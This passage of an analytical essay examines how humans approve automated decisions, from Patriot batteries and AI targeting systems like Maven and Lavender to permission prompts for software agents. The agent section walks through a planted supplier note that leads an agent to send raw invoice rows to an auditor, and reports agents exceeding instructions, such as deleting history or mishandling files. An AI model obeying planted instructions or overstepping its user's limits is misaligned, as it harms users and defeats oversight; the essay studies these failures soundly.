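One reply is that a brief veto window can be acceptable if other limits keep the possible harm small. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses the term *damage potential* for the harm a system could do before a person corrects it. Damage potential depends on how dangerous the system's task is, where it operates and how long the correction takes. If a faulty system fires every five seconds and its operator needs 20 seconds to notice and stop it, it will fire about four shots before it stops. Commanders can reduce that harm by limiting where,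 when and at what the system may fire, but the events of 2003 exposed weaknesses in all three kinds of limit.

- *Area.* Automatic fire is safer where no friendly or civilian aircraft fly. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Such corridors work only if the people planning flights and the people placing missile batteries share information. The British inquiry found that the Tornado's route did not take the Patriot batteries' positions into account.
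- *Duration.* A crew can switch to automatic mode only when an attack is likely. Putting the launchers on standby was meant to give commanders similar control over when Patriot could fire, but one misunderstood order removed it. The tactical director needed a clear warning that readying a launcher would make it fire.
- *Target type.* A system that fires only at missiles should kill nobody, since missiles have no crew. But Patriot had no general air-defence role in Iraq, and its crews fired on both aircraft believing them to be missiles. This limit is only as good as the computer's classification. Narrower criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, might have spared the Tornado, but they could also have missed a missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

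## Approval: deciding on targets that software proposes

An officer deciding whether to strike a building has no physical deadline like that of a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile. There is usually time to require approval, which puts a human in the loop. But software and other people have already made most of the judgments behind a proposal by the time it reaches the officer.

### From database to strike

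Suppose a decision-support system proposes attacking a warehouse because an intelligence database lists it as a missile store. Procedures differ between armed forces, but the proposal goes through roughly these steps:

1. *Data.* Sensors and analysts supply images, intercepted messages and database entries, some of them years old.
2. *Nomination.* Software or an analyst picks out the warehouse as a possible target.
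3. *Verification.* Analysts confirm that it is still a missile store and that the coordinates are right.
4. *Legal review.* A military lawyer considers whether the law allows the attack.
5. *Collateral-damage estimate.* Planners choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians it would kill at that time of day.
6. *Approval.* A commander accepts or rejects the target.
7. *Strike.* A crew launches the weapon, and analysts later assess the damage.

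The commander can see that each step took place but often can't tell how well someone carried it out.

| Step | What the approver can usually check | What the approver usually has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The date of an image or entry, if the screen shows it | Whether another system holds something newer |
| Nomination | The stated reason for choosing the target | What the software or analyst overlooked |
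| Verification | Who signed it off, and when | Whether that person looked at any new evidence |
| Legal review | The lawyer's reasoning | The facts the lawyer relied on |
| Collateral-damage estimate | Whether the number is within the permitted limit | Who is really in the building |
| Strike | Live video, if there is any | What has changed since the last image |

Now suppose the entry is out of date and the warehouse stores food. The lawyer considers whether it is legal to attack a missile store, and it is. The planners expect few civilians inside a military building, so their casualty estimate is low. If four reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of catching the mistake, it would get past all of them about 6% of the time. But if all four rely only on this entry, it will get past them every time.

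### Maven and the smaller targeting cell

The American military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Analysts were then spending 16-hour days watching this video, according to *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

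Maven now combines satellite images, radar and reports from human sources. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that Maven can suggest targets, help rank them and work out the munitions and fuel for a strike, while language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents. Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to remove people from the process. But Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not know whether a person was always involved in approving strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

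In a much-repeated comparison, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could use Maven to roughly match the output of an Iraq war targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

The comparison covers output but not accuracy. If the older cell spent 20 hours of staff time on each target, the newer one would spend 12 minutes. Losing much of that time may do no harm, since Stanley describes analysts turning between eight disconnected screens. But a cell of 2,000 is more likely than a smaller one to include someone who knows the area and remembers that a building has changed hands.

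Evidence on accuracy is limited. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since, and the figures are of little use for judging its accuracy on buildings, which planners often take from a database. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi found no evidence that the system's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which increased after Maven was introduced. Maven did not necessarily cause the increase, because the forces there may also have changed what they attacked and how often.

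*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to American officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He did not specify which part of the process took seconds. If the whole process did, no one could have reviewed much, but an officer could still have taken an hour to decide if only the search for data was that fast.

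### How long does each decision get?

The number of targets limits the time officers have to approve each one. For example, if software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours, officers who spend all their working time on these targets must divide that time among them.

| Arrangement | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| One officer working an eight-hour shift | 29 seconds |
| One officer working all 24 hours | 86 seconds |
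| Twenty officers, each working an eight-hour shift | 9.6 minutes |
| Twenty officers at their desks all 24 hours | 29 minutes |

The last row requires 60 people if each works eight hours. A commander who must personally approve all 1,000 targets still has at most 86 seconds for each, no matter how many reviewers there are, and is mostly deciding whether to trust the reviewers.

The number is realistic. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Maven, with Claude built into it, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. But planners choose many fixed targets long before a war, so reviewers can have months or years to check them. The illustration applies better to targets that software finds during the fighting.

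A force can make better use of limited time by checking the riskiest targets first. Suppose it takes 30 minutes to get a recent satellite image, compare it with an older one and search maps and websites for the address. Checking all 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. If 50 depend on data more than five years old, checking those would take 25 hours, which four people could do in one shift. Software can easily sort targets by the age of their data. The commander must then be willing to postpone any strike that nobody has checked.

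The US Air Force has been testing whether software can also improve the options people choose from. In its DASH experiments, which began in 2025, military teams and software proposed responses to simulated battle problems. The Air Force reported that in the second experiment the software took less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working without it. A general involved in the programme later said that not all of these options were workable. In the third experiment, the Air Force judged 97% of the best software's recommendations viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the options from people working without software, who took up to 19 minutes.

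These results are good evidence that software can help a rushed planner, but much weaker evidence about approval, because the published figures measure how good the options were, not whether people rejected the bad ones. At a 97% success rate, a thousand recommendations would still include 30 failures. A tactically valid plan, with the right aircraft and weapon arriving on time, can also target the wrong building.

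### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known dispute about quick approvals concerns two systems that Israel used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Gospel proposed buildings to attack, and Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender': The AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

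That check could catch only women listed by mistake. The armed groups had few or no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably an error, but a male civilian who shared a fighter's name would pass. At 20 seconds per name, 26 people could check all 37,000 names in one eight-hour shift.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an army can require independent examinations that its analysts skip under pressure. To establish whether analysts examined each target, an investigator would need records of what they opened and for how long.

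Later accounts add less evidence than readers might expect from their number. Responsible Statecraft's description of approvals that took a few seconds relies on +972. Just Security refers to reports that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations like human decisions. In the *Black Box Warfare* survey, Israeli military personnel were reluctant to rely on software, but the officers in Gaza were under orders and had commanders demanding more targets.

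Those orders may matter more than how long an analyst spends on each target. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (The New York Times, December 2024) reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. An analyst who spent 20 minutes on a target instead of 20 seconds might have found more mistaken identities, but the order would still have allowed a strike on a correctly identified low-ranking fighter at home with 15 relatives and neighbours.

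Commanders also decided how high a Lavender score had to be before someone became a target. Suppose a strict cut-off marks 10,000 people, of whom 5% are civilians, and a looser one marks 30,000, of whom 15% are civilians. The looser cut-off triples the list but multiplies the number of civilians on it by nine, from 500 to 4,500. An analyst looking at one name would see neither total. The software makes it possible to attack so many people, but the commanders choose the cut-off and how many civilian deaths they will accept.

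### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base.

Michigan Public (2026) reports at least 165 people killed, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175. Iranian state media count 182, made up of 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder's lower estimate of about 120 covers only children.

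Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* sets out the evidence that American forces were responsible. Munitions experts found that fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. A video shows one hitting the neighbouring base the same day. A preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible, although President Trump had at first blamed Iran.

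The school building had once been part of the base. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The school had a painted sports field, blue and pink walls, and years of material online. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to US commands, still listed the building as part of the military site. According to Just Security, officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that entry to create the strike coordinates without checking it against recent images.

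Events inside the American system are less certain because the accounts come mostly from unnamed officials. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Reviewers looked at the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

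The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, its age can't be the whole explanation, because images from 2019 would already have shown the fence and the separate entrances. Someone who expected a military building may not have looked for signs of a school. Albergotti's sources add that without an older image for comparison, a reviewer had little reason to doubt the label.

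At least two other checks could have caught the error. Albergotti writes that human reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody has established whether anyone requested that comparison. Commanders can also order *target vetting*, an optional check of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command ordered it.

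The most serious allegation is that officials knew the data might be wrong. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers ignored them for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab, which reports CNN's findings, adds that analysts could not update all the information before the war began. If the sources are right, this was nearly the reverse of automation bias, because people went ahead despite a correct warning from the software, and better alerts alone would not have saved the school.

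There is no public evidence that AI chose the school as a target. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame human analysts, and officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was likely. Members of Congress asked the defence secretary whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams. Central Command declined to comment on AI because of the investigation. Maven may still have passed on an existing mistake by copying the DIA's label into the strike plan and making it look freshly confirmed, a risk that Just Security raises.

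Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible, because software can easily search public maps and people had failed to correct the entry for about a decade. But someone prepared to remove the target would still have needed to see the search result. American forces made a similar mistake without modern AI in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map.

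Legal review offered little protection in Minab because, as Just Security explains, a lawyer who relied on the old entry could not have discovered the error. Both Just Security and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) focus instead on the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The school was a fixed building whose use was visible in commercial satellite images, so the usual excuses of haste and missing information are weak. A single approval may also have covered all three missiles. After the first one hit, the principal moved children into a prayer room, which the second struck. It is not known whether anyone reassessed the target between the two strikes.

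The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers said the general had submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held it since, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. In May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Associated Press (2026) found that there was still no final accounting more than 120 days after the strike, although the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school.

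Lawmakers again demanded the findings in mid-July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The same week, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that is normally part of such an investigation. That review could show which entry the planners used and who had seen the warnings. The account above therefore depends on leaks, and a published report could change it.

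### Testimony to Congress

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. This was apparently the hearing listed in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. The commission heard from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy researchers and Joe Chapa, who studies applied ethics. It also entered the +972 article on Lavender into the record.

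In June, more than 200 civil society groups and advocates jointly called for an immediate halt to the use of AI in "kill chains", the military term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) reports their view that a human in the loop may only rubber-stamp killing at greater speed and scale. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until there are rules for it.

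The pace illustration supports part of the case for a halt, which would slow the flow of targets and give each approver more time. Minab is a poor argument for a halt, though, because the known failures were an old database, an unconnected tool and apparently a decision to skip checks. All of these can happen without AI, and some targeting experts want more AI to connect the databases and flag anomalies.

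Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was Project Maven's first director, criticises the human side instead. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had become a dying career during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Approval becomes weaker when a military adopts software that produces more targets while it has fewer people able to question them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't prevent this, since it excludes decision-support software.

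### Can lawful strikes add up to less restraint?

Verifying every target perfectly would not settle how many targets an army should attack. The legal scholars Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that producing targets faster weakens restraint in war even when each strike is lawful.

The argument depends on the legal rule of proportionality, which applies to the harm from each attack separately and sets no maximum for the number of attacks in a day. When analysts needed weeks to develop a target, the shortage of targets imposed an unwritten limit. Commanders had to save their effort for the most important targets, and a bombing campaign could run out of targets.

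Suppose each strike in a campaign is lawful and can be expected to kill two civilians. Striking ten targets a day would then kill about 20 civilians a day, and striking 250 would kill about 500. The approvers may be equally careful and apply the same standard in both cases. The increase comes entirely from the number of targets, which no approver has to justify.

A longer list of targets can also make restraint easier. A commander who plans to strike ten targets can choose those that endanger the fewest civilians from a list of 250, but has no such choice with a list of ten. More strikes early in a war might also shorten it, which could save lives overall. The law on when states may use force also requires the whole campaign to be proportionate to its purpose, but that judgment belongs to governments and does little to help an officer decide whether to approve a particular target.

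Whether speed weakens restraint therefore depends on whether commanders choose from the list of proposed targets or try to work through all of it. The evidence so far suggests that they try to work through it. Officers told +972 that their superiors constantly demanded more targets in Gaza, and Stanley presented the number of targets struck in Iran as an achievement.

A force could replace the lost limit with a deliberate one, such as a ceiling on the total number of civilians its strikes may endanger each day. Someone senior would have to set the ceiling and add up the estimates, because officers who see one target at a time can't. Israel had such a ceiling in October 2023. According to The New York Times' 2024 investigation, the ceiling allowed planned strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, and the military lifted it after two days.

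## Approval requests from software agents

Programmers who work with AI may have to approve hundreds of actions a day, each with much lower stakes than an airstrike. A *software agent* is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a task, such as editing files, running commands or clicking through websites. Many agents pause before a risky step and display a *permission prompt*, which puts the user in the loop for that step.

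Prompts are only part of the supervision. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at a single large technology company, and found four forms:

- setting limits before the agent starts, such as a list of things it may never delete
- agreeing on a plan with the agent
- watching it work and stopping it if necessary
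- reviewing the result afterwards

The developers rarely watched an agent live. They gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, and then checked the result.

### One session

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The table below adds to this example the points at which an agent might typically involve the user. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks about every file change and command in its manual mode, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

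| Step | What the user sees | What is left out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes a plan | A list of steps | Whether the agent will keep to it |
| It reads the invoices and a supplier's note | Usually no prompt, because reading changes nothing | The note contains planted instructions to copy the raw invoice rows |
| It creates a file called report.csv | A request to run a command | The effect of the command, which is to put raw rows in the file |
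| It sends the file to the auditor | The tool, the file name and the recipient | Where the file's contents came from, and the user's original restriction |

The last request looks harmless because the user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient. The user would notice the problem only by connecting this request with an earlier step.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt helps. They had 80 unpaid volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. The last column is calculated from their results, with each refusal of an unsafe request counted as a hit.

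| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds | 1.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds | 1.4 |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds | 1.6 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds | 1.8 |

More information made people better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and also more inclined to refuse. The last display's advantage over the full log is uncertain because the plausible range for the difference includes zero. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

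For someone with 100 requests a day, the last display, which is the better prompt, would add about 28 minutes of reading compared with the first. If nearly all the requests were safe and the refusal rates stayed the same, the person would also wrongly refuse about 14 safe requests instead of eight.

### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better displays alone cannot solve the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

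1. The user of an agent is also its overseer. The same person wants the task finished and has to judge whether each step is safe.
2. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them.
3. Repeated prompts cause *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.
4. People who hand over the work lose the skills they need to judge it, as Bainbridge argued about industrial plants.
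5. Developers may treat approvals as a sign that the agent did well and use them in training. Approvals from tired people would then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely.

The first step describes how these products work, so it needs no experiment. The evidence for the second is mostly self-reported. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they skimmed the agent's output because there was so much of it, and that they had to review the code again after each correction because the agent might have changed something else. One developer had released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and was more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

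One developer read and approved every line instead of skimming, because colleagues would rely on him to know how the code worked. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn developers of agents not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

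Mitchell and colleagues' sources on approval fatigue include an Anthropic engineering post, an anonymous website and older research on bored drone operators. Their descriptions of how tedious the job feels come from a personal blog and a Reddit post. Anthropic has since published stronger evidence.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so neither rate proves that users were careless.

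In a controlled test, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, but approving it would not run anything dangerous. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

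This is the best available measurement of approval fatigue, but it has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Some of the decline could reflect differences between short and long sessions, unless the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that reduces interruptions.

That feature, called *auto mode*, uses a language model to check risky actions and block dangerous ones. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused six of the 116 that it missed, so adding human approval to auto mode would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

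People did much better in other experiments. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest prompt. They had nothing else to do and saw only 12 requests, half of them unsafe. A programmer in the middle of a project is more like Anthropic's testers.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a kind of command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, so at least six involved both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

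This evidence supports the third step of Mitchell and colleagues' argument better than the fourth. A decline within one session is fatigue, and a break might reverse it. The main measurements of lost skill come from other work, such as the colonoscopy study, not from people who have overseen agents for months. The training loop in the fifth step is a plausible hypothesis that Mitchell and colleagues do not test.

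Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people have to authorise an agent's actions, rather than evaluate results as they do with a search engine. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to rule it out.

### Three months of reviewing conversations

Faas and colleagues studied supervision as part of a regular job. Eight tutors reviewed a teaching chatbot, which was not a software agent, but the task resembled reviewing an agent's logs after the fact.

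The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. After the first workshop they made six changes, which the tutors used for about the last three weeks.

| Change | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose what to review, for example by length | Valued for the control it gave, though the work stayed repetitive |
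| Peer sharing | Let tutors show one another conversations and comment on them | Created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own reviews | Valued, but one tutor wanted it more often |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Little discussed; one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over |
| Student messages | Let tutors correct a mistake directly | Made interventions more targeted, but students couldn't reply |
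| Revised chatbot instructions | Put the tutors' earlier comments into effect | Tutors still doubted that their later comments mattered |

Seven of the eight tutors rated their mastery, meaning their sense of being able to do the job well, higher than before, and the eighth gave the same rating. But all except one rated the work as equally or less connected to other people, even though they had praised peer sharing. Faas and colleagues suggest that sharing made the tutors notice how little contact the work normally involved. With eight people and no comparison group, the ratings could also reflect practice or the approaching end of term.

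The tutors also had no agreed standard for the chatbot's behaviour. One noticed that he had judged the same kind of behaviour differently in two conversations. An interface can reveal such disagreements, but someone in charge has to decide what the system should do. The same applies when a company's programmers disagree about what an agent may change.

### Four remedies and their costs

Fewer, better-chosen approval requests save the user's attention for the decisions that need it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose agents can edit the user's project files without asking. They must ask before submitting a computing job or writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, where a change could alter the agents' own permissions.

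*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending a tired reviewer too many requests can make a system less safe. Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a session, four of them dangerous, and the user catches 17% of dangerous requests among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the four are spread evenly, the user catches an average of 0.32 dangerous requests per session. If a filter passes on only 20 requests, including three of the four dangerous ones, the average rises to 0.51, even though the user never sees the fourth. The user still misses most of the dangerous requests, so the remaining prompts also have to be easier to judge.

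*Limits set in advance* can remove an agent's need to ask for approval. A *sandbox* is a closed-off environment that keeps an agent from reaching the rest of the computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. However, someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the internet may not work inside the sandbox.

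Users can also set standing rules, but these may not help much. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another relied on automated review, and a third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

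The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that wrote them blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% for the group that was asked to approve every action. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. They may have been less careful because they thought their rules already protected them, though the experiment did not test this. The rules did not reliably save time either, once the time spent writing them is included.

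*Deliberate friction* makes people think before they approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking users to commit to their own view first, or to state the assumption behind an approval. Friction takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. A question that appears before every action would also become routine, so it makes sense to reserve friction for actions that are hard to undo.

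*Batch review* lets the agent finish a unit of work and then shows all the changes together, so the reviewer can see how they fit more easily than with individual prompts. It suits code that a programmer can restore to an earlier version, but it comes too late to stop the agent from sending an email or deleting a database. Large batches are also tiring to read, and tools that speed up the reading can mislead reviewers. According to Hossain and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that an interface that helped people find errors faster also gave them false confidence.

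Whichever remedy an employer chooses, it can test reviewers with planted errors and offer a break or more training to those who miss them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this but warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance.

### Relying less on live approval

People seem more willing to challenge a plan than a single command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Users therefore do more than click through when the question concerns their own goals, but plan review doesn't necessarily catch more threats, since they may reject a plan because of its design rather than its danger.

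*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents that operate websites, with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to correct such actions, once visible, by as much. This favours putting effort into the plan, where mistakes are easy to fix, over relying on someone to catch them while the agent is working.

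Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. This takes the human out of the loop for most individual actions, but the user still sets the task and can review the result. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different tasks.

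Automated checks also make mistakes. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined involved consent, such as whether a request to "clean up" some work covered deleting its history. The user can best answer that question, which is a good reason to keep asking about irreversible actions whose authorisation is unclear. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

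If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By then the user may have been doing something else for hours, and the requests are likely to be harder than average. A one-line command doesn't give the user enough information to answer them well. The user also needs to know what the agent has done so far, what it was trying to do and why the check blocked the action.

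## Models that place human judgment before launch

Some military writers want commanders to decide what an autonomous weapon may attack, where and for how long, before activating it. Nobody would have to approve each attack, so in the usual terms the human would be out of the loop. A programmer who confines an agent to a sandbox similarly makes the main safety decision before the agent starts work. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) describes growing agreement that people can exercise their judgment before deployment, but argues that some minimum of human agency must remain.

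### Where the loop begins

Joseph Chapa, the US Air Force's first chief officer for responsible AI ethics, objects that "in the loop" means little until someone specifies what the loop covers. His example in Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of air, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The human is in the loop if it includes the decision to fire, but not if it covers only the interception.

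In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) goes further and argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it.

Chapa's complaint is fair but easy to answer by naming the decision in question. Deveraux's version has a more serious drawback, because if a human is always in the loop, the phrase no longer distinguishes the AMRAAM, whose pilot chose one particular aircraft, from a weapon that finds its own targets. Even a landmine would have a human in the loop, because someone set its trigger weight and decided where to bury it. Deveraux accepts this and treats mines as a precedent, while acknowledging that their victims are sometimes civilians.

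American forces have been more willing to let a weapon make the final choice of target when its search area is small. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army fired artillery shells that destroyed nearly 50 vehicles. Each submunition in the shells scanned a circle about 150 metres across. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, which could search a much larger area, passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary whom Deveraux quotes, says that officials feared unintended attacks, especially as the search area or the length of the mission grew.

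### Four pillars and a supply road

Deveraux wants policy to specify what a commander must do before using such a weapon, and groups the requirements under four pillars. One of his hypothetical missions illustrates them. Armed drones circle above a main road that the enemy needs for moving fuel and ammunition, possibly too far away for good radio contact. They are allowed to attack any group of three or more vehicles, or anything they identify as a bulk fuel carrier.

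| Pillar | What it requires | On the supply road |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Planners and operators train on the weapon and earn a formal qualification | Certified operators help to plan the mission at headquarters and monitor the drones if they can |
| Authority | Policy states which commanders may release which weapons | The responsible commander authorises the mission in a published order |
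| Restrictions | Policy rules out certain targets, and planners set areas, routes and a maximum time without human contact | The drones stay over the road, attack only what fits the description and operate during set hours |
| Accountability | Units report and investigate mistakes, and share the lessons | Staff check strikes afterwards and keep track of every drone, and unused drones return or self-destruct |

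Deveraux argues that when a trained staff plans a lawful attack, the planning supplies the necessary human judgment. He would let division or joint task force headquarters release the most controversial weapons, such as those operating deep in enemy territory, and let brigades or battalions release the others. He warns that requiring the defence secretary to approve every release would make the weapons too hard to use.

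Certification addresses a cause of past accidents, such as gaps in Patriot crews' training. The restrictions are less reassuring for this mission. Elsewhere in the monograph, Deveraux suggests forbidding attacks on wheeled military vehicles that resemble civilian ones, and he limits another drone mission to armoured or tracked vehicles. Supply lorries are usually wheeled, so a commander who wants to cut off the enemy's fuel would have to give up one of the safest restrictions.

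Deveraux notes that the drones could strike without anyone at headquarters knowing, which also leaves a gap in accountability. Investigators would first have to discover that a strike had happened, perhaps from surveillance images taken hours later.

### Command instead of control

In *mission command*, a military practice with Prussian origins, a commander states the purpose of an operation, the general method and the desired result. Subordinates use their initiative within this statement, called the *commander's intent*. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose treating machines as subordinates of this kind. They take the term "meaningful human command" from Devitt, who in 2023 suggested "advance control directives" for weapons, modelled on the instructions patients leave about their future medical care.

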